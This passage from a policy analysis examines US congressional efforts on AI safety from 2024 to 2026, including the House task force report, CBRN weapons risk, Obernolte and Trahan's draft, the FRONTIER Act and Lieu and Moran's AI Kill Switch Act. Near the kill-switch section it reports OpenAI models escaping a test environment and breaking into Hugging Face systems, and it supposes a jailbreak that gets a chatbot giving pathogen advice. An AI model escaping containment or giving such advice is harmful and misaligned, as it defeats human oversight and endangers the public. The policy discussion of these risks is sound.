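Klobuchar had said on 30 July that she and Thune would move the bill forward "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Cruz had already cancelled one markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, to focus on child safety. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September, which added urgency, and Thune told reporters that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election.

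By the end of September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not reached an agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had also blocked a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill does not appear to have been introduced by early December. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends on 3 January 2027.

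The Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee of both chambers to work on AI legislation, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson promised an ambitious AI agenda for January. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a plan from the first day that would support outside evaluators and reduce biological risk, and suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

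A special committee might solve the problem the roadmap described, that AI belongs to no existing committee, though the existing ones may resist losing control. A testing law would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as most bills do. Hickenlooper thought the Democrats could hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to pass it, and Trump could still veto it.

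## The House task force report of December 2024

The House task force published its report on AI in December 2024, seven months after the four senators published their roadmap. The task force gave little space to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it saw too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. Its two leaders have since sponsored bills on catastrophic risk that go well beyond its recommendations.

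### The task force and its principles

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created the task force in February 2024 and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, as co-chair. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives the report's contents as 15 chapters, 66 findings and 89 recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) puts the number of recommendations at 85.

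The task force adopted seven principles, three of which most shaped its treatment of dangerous uses of AI. Members asked whether AI had created a new issue before they proposed a rule. They preferred to rely on the agencies that already regulated each sector, such as medicine or finance. They also wanted Congress to proceed step by step because the technology was changing quickly.

Kudrin and colleagues thought the House members had gone further than the senators, whom critics had faulted for lacking specific proposals. On weapons, however, the senators were more specific, since they had put nuclear testing and CBRN threats at the top of their list of defence priorities.

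### What the members concluded about weapons

None of the recommendations in the national security chapter is about AI helping someone make a CBRN weapon. The members wanted Congress to oversee military and other national security uses of AI, and the Pentagon to train more of its staff to use it. They wrote at length about China and were gravely concerned by its lower standards for turning AI into a weapon. The weapons they discussed were mostly drones and other systems that can select targets themselves. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on such weapons, and wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings.

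Misuse comes up mainly in the chapter on open and closed systems. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the members accepted that publishing a model's weights helps research and competition but carries risks. Malicious people might misuse the model, foreign rivals might use it to speed up their own work, and existing harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might get worse. The members found only limited evidence at the time for restricting open models. They wanted Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and keep watching for new ones.

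The Department of Homeland Security had sounded more worried in April 2024, when it published parts of the evaluation that Biden had ordered. *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024) reported the department's view that AI would make it easier to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks. The two judgments don't strictly conflict, because the department was describing where the technology was heading, while the task force was asking whether the evidence justified restricting the open release of models. An open model could make an attack easier than it was ten years ago and still add nothing to what a closed model or a search engine offers.

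The evidence was "limited" in December 2024 mostly because researchers had hardly looked, not because they had looked hard and found little danger. The RAND exercise, for example, had been too small to settle the question. Some evidence did suggest a danger. In September OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model a "medium" CBRN risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That model was closed, but open models had tended to catch up with closed ones eventually.

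The finding also soon became outdated because, nine days after the task force reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that matched leading American ones on many tests. An American restriction would not have covered it, which supports what Zuckerberg had said about foreign models at the first forum. The release also gave Congress less time to gather evidence than it might have hoped, because it could no longer count on the best open models staying far behind the best closed ones.

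### Is an AI-assisted biological weapon a new problem?

The members' principle of checking whether an issue is new to AI is a sensible precaution against duplicate laws. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, quotes a passage in which they recognized that some issues are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". For other issues, existing law may be enough.

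One argument against new legislation on AI and biological weapons is that the problem is old and existing law already covers it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, before it could have had a chatbot's help. In 1990 Congress made it a federal crime to develop or possess such a weapon, with a maximum penalty of life in prison. Prosecutors can use that law whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

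But an attack involves several people and several activities, and the answer changes from one to the next. This is roughly how things stood when the task force reported:

| Activity | Federal law in December 2024 | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Making or possessing a biological weapon | A crime | Nothing about the law, though more people might be able to do it |
| Keeping a dangerous pathogen | Laboratories must register if the pathogen is on an official list | A design tool might produce an organism that is not on the list |
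| Teaching someone to make a weapon | A crime if the teacher intends or knows that the student will use it for violence | A model's developer normally knows nothing about the user's plans |
| Selling custom DNA | No general duty to screen orders | A design tool might disguise a dangerous sequence |
| Releasing a powerful AI model | No general duty to test it for dangerous abilities first | The activity itself is new |

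Congress passed the law in the teaching row in 1999, when people were worried about bomb-making instructions online. It depends on what the teacher knows or intends, so a chemist who knowingly coaches a terrorist can go to prison. If a company's AI model gives the same help, the company probably has not committed that crime, because nobody there knew about the conversation.

A defender of existing law could reply that a publisher of chemistry textbooks is in the same position, and that nobody thinks textbooks need a licence. That is a fair reply if a model does no more than a textbook, but a model that can diagnose a failed experiment and suggest what to try next is closer to the chemist. The novelty test therefore depends on how much uplift a model provides, which the task force did not have the evidence to judge. Members could have used the principle to argue for measuring uplift first,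 but not to show that existing law was enough.

The members seem to have recognized this difficulty in general terms. They wrote that newly emerged AI issues call for a closer look at whether the rules already in place deal with them well. The Center for AI Policy welcomed that sentence.

### Existing regulators and small steps

Relying on existing regulators works well where AI is part of a product that an agency already understands. The Food and Drug Administration can judge software that reads X-rays, and a banking regulator can ask how a lender's model treats applicants. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told Tech Policy Press that this approach would keep oversight "practical and precise". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the same approach in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024).

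A general-purpose chatbot has no such regulator. The health and agriculture departments oversee laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but they have no authority over a company that trains a language model, and someone planning an attack at home is not a customer of any regulated industry. NIST, the federal standards institute, can write tests for models but cannot require anyone to use them. Titus and Ng had both wanted tighter checks on companies that supply biological materials, which would fit this principle better than regulating the models. Congress would still have had to give an agency the power to require those checks.

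Existing regulators can also lose their authority. One of the existing programmes most relevant to chemical weapons was not operating when the task force reported. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security had inspected chemical plants to make sure that terrorists could not steal or set off dangerous chemicals, but Congress let the authority for the programme lapse in July 2023 and had not renewed it.

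Proceeding in small steps lets Congress correct its mistakes if it discovers them in time. If an AI system turns down too many qualified borrowers, regulators can compare thousands of decisions and change the rule. Biological attacks are too rare for regulators to learn much from them, and a single one could be catastrophic. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, objected that the task force's approach was "ex-post", meaning the government would act after harm had occurred. Her objection, which was mostly about consumers and children, applies more strongly to weapons.

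Congress could, however, take small steps before any harm occurs. It could begin by requiring developers to test their models for a few dangerous abilities and report the results, then decide later whether a bad result should block a release.

### The dispute over catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy warmly praised Obernolte and Lieu. But its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that the 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and did not discuss AI agents escaping human control. He also wrote that the report's discussion of CBRN risks assumed AI would "never be able to effectively coach" terrorists or hostile governments in building such weapons.

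The word count proves little, since the members could have discussed a nerve agent or a plague without calling it catastrophic. "Never" is also too strong, because the finding on open models was about the evidence at the time, and Kudrin and colleagues read it as leaving room for restrictions later. The members would also have had no reason to keep monitoring AI if they thought it could never help with weapons.

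A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. Green-Lowe objected that the members admitted some threats might need new rules but gave too little detail about how or when Congress would create them. The finding on open models does not specify, for example, whether a laboratory trial showing that an open model doubled a novice's chance of success would be enough to restrict it. Without a threshold agreed in advance, someone could always call the evidence limited. The Center for AI Policy proposed a new federal agency, a Frontier AI Administration, that could issue binding rules.

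Few other people objected on these grounds. Iyer and Hendrix gathered fifteen reactions, none of which mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They included only the friendly opening of Green-Lowe's statement. Most of the critics wanted stronger protection for civil rights, workers, privacy or copyright. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, for example, thought the members had described many harms but offered few meaningful remedies, and had heavily favoured AI adoption.

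Neil Chilson, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, made the best case for the members. He approved of their decision to put "demonstrable harms over speculative risks" and to reject alarm about AI doom. He also praised their call for rigorous testing, complaining that existing methods relied more on "vibes" than on results anyone could verify. His argument has some merit, because rules written for an imagined danger do harm, such as slowing medical research, and may miss the real danger. Senators had already heard one overstated claim, in Casagrande's early account of the RAND results.

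But Chilson's distinction between demonstrable and speculative harm leaves out danger that researchers can demonstrate before anyone is hurt. For example, they can test whether a model helps beginners grow a harmless microbe. If Congress accepted a well-run laboratory trial as a demonstration, Chilson and Green-Lowe would have less to disagree about. The task force did recommend federal support for research on evaluating AI and for common standards, and both men welcomed that. Someone would have to pay for trials large enough to give a clear answer, since even the one that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025 was too small.

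Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked most of the members' principles but complained that they had avoided the biggest question, whether federal law should override state laws on AI. The members had described several ways for federal law to do so and asked for a study. Thierer warned that if Congress didn't settle the question, the states would adopt conflicting rules. When Obernolte returned to the question in 2026, he also said much more about catastrophe.

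### Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Four other members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft was almost as long as the task force report and, like the report, covered much besides safety, including job training, fraud and scientific research.

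Its rules on the most advanced models depart from the task force's advice by covering general-purpose models whatever people use them for, instead of leaving each use to its own regulator. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, what levels of risk they treat as thresholds, and how they protect their model weights from theft. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court to intervene.

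The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions catastrophic risk repeatedly but names no weapons, so much depends on how that term is defined. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses much of the same vocabulary and has the same $500 million limit. Its definition includes a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With a similar definition, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require large companies to publish how they test their models for help with weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this, so the main effect would be to prevent them from stopping and to require the same of rivals that do less.

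The audits would add more. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would license independent organizations to check whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. In 2023, Mądry's audience had asked why OpenAI's advisory body consisted only of OpenAI employees, and outside audits would partly address that concern. The auditors could examine test results that a company had kept out of its public reports for national security or public safety reasons, which would be useful for pathogens and nerve agents. But each developer would hire its own auditor and might drop one that was too strict. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a material failure of independence, but people harmed by a model could not sue the auditor that had approved it, which removes another reason for the auditor to be careful.

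There is a more serious gap for open-weight models. A developer would have to publish its risk assessment before or when it released a new model. If it published the assessment and the weights on the same day, objections would come too late, because thousands of people might already have copies. The government would not have to approve the release. A court might block a release if the company had broken the rules, but a company that followed a weak framework would have to fail an audit before a court could act.

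Small developers would be exempt from both the framework and the audits. This exemption suits a policy aimed at chatbots, which are extremely expensive to build. But universities and small companies can build biological design tools, so the rule would miss many of the models that most worried the NSCEB's staff. Congress could cover these models by adding a separate test for models trained on data about dangerous viruses, as Pannu in effect suggested in 2025.

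The draft would also put CAISI into law, authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The Department of Energy and NIST would set up a testing programme involving the national laboratories. Trahan's summary does not say that the laboratories would test for weapons knowledge, but they have the necessary experts. In their roadmap, the senators had wanted similar testing and explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons.

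In return for these duties, developers would get three years without state laws aimed specifically at how they build models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the draft came out, so the question of state laws was already a practical one. The time limit makes the bargain less risky for people who doubt the federal rules will work. But if the federal definition of catastrophic risk excluded some route to a weapon, states could not close that gap by regulating developers until the three years were up.

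### What happened to the draft

Obernolte and Trahan published the draft to get comments, and they received many. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action but lists opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

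The sponsors responded by moving parts of the draft into smaller bills. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On 23 July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It keeps the provisions most relevant to weapons risk: public reports, risk assessments, independent audits and prompt notice of serious incidents. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had served on the task force, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

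Franklin said the bill was aimed at only a handful of companies, which fits the task force's preference for narrow rules. Obernolte could fairly argue that the bill was the next step now that the models had become more capable. He said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". Green-Lowe had found the word "catastrophic" only in a footnote in the task force's 2024 report.

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December either.

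### Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act

On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for emergencies. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu warned that powerful AI systems could "go rogue" and resist human intervention. According to Green-Lowe, the task force Lieu co-chaired had not discussed that danger.

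The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Its orders would depend on the threat and could range from slowing a model down or limiting its users to shutting it off. Companies would have to keep the technical means to do all of this. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives no example involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

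The bill could still help with one kind of weapons emergency. If someone found a way around a popular chatbot's filters and posted it online, the chatbot might start giving reliable advice on making a pathogen more contagious. The company might fix the problem within hours. If it refused or was slow, the department could order it to restrict biology questions or suspend the model until the filters worked again. Companies would also have to keep records of serious incidents, including the model's weights and data on how it had operated, which could help investigators find the cause. Depending on what the data included, investigators might also trace whoever asked the dangerous questions.

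A shutdown would not take back advice the model had already given, and neither would the off-switch Bengio proposed in 2023. It would do even less about open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The bill might not cover some open models at all. It would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that gives its model away may earn much less than that from it, even if the model is dangerous.

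| | Great American AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Lieu and Moran |
| Companies covered | Those with more than $500 million in revenue, for frameworks and audits | Those earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing power |
| Main effect on weapons risk | Companies assess the risk and auditors check their work | The government can restrict a model in an emergency |
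| Who is in charge | CAISI, with attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for ignoring a shutdown order |
| Open-weight models already downloaded | Cannot recall them | Cannot recall them |

The two bills would work better together. The government could use audits to identify which models were dangerous enough to watch, and emergency powers to respond if an audit missed a problem. Neither bill would give the government the power Bengio and Russell had wanted, to require a developer to prove a model safe before releasing it.

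Lieu also said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so advanced that the Commerce Department had used its export-control authority to restrict access to them. An existing regulator had applied an existing law to a new problem, much as the task force had recommended. The restriction worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and could decide who used the models.

Groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI supported Lieu and Moran's bill, but it does not appear to have received a vote by early December 2026. The bill and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027. If they lapse, supporters would have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats control.
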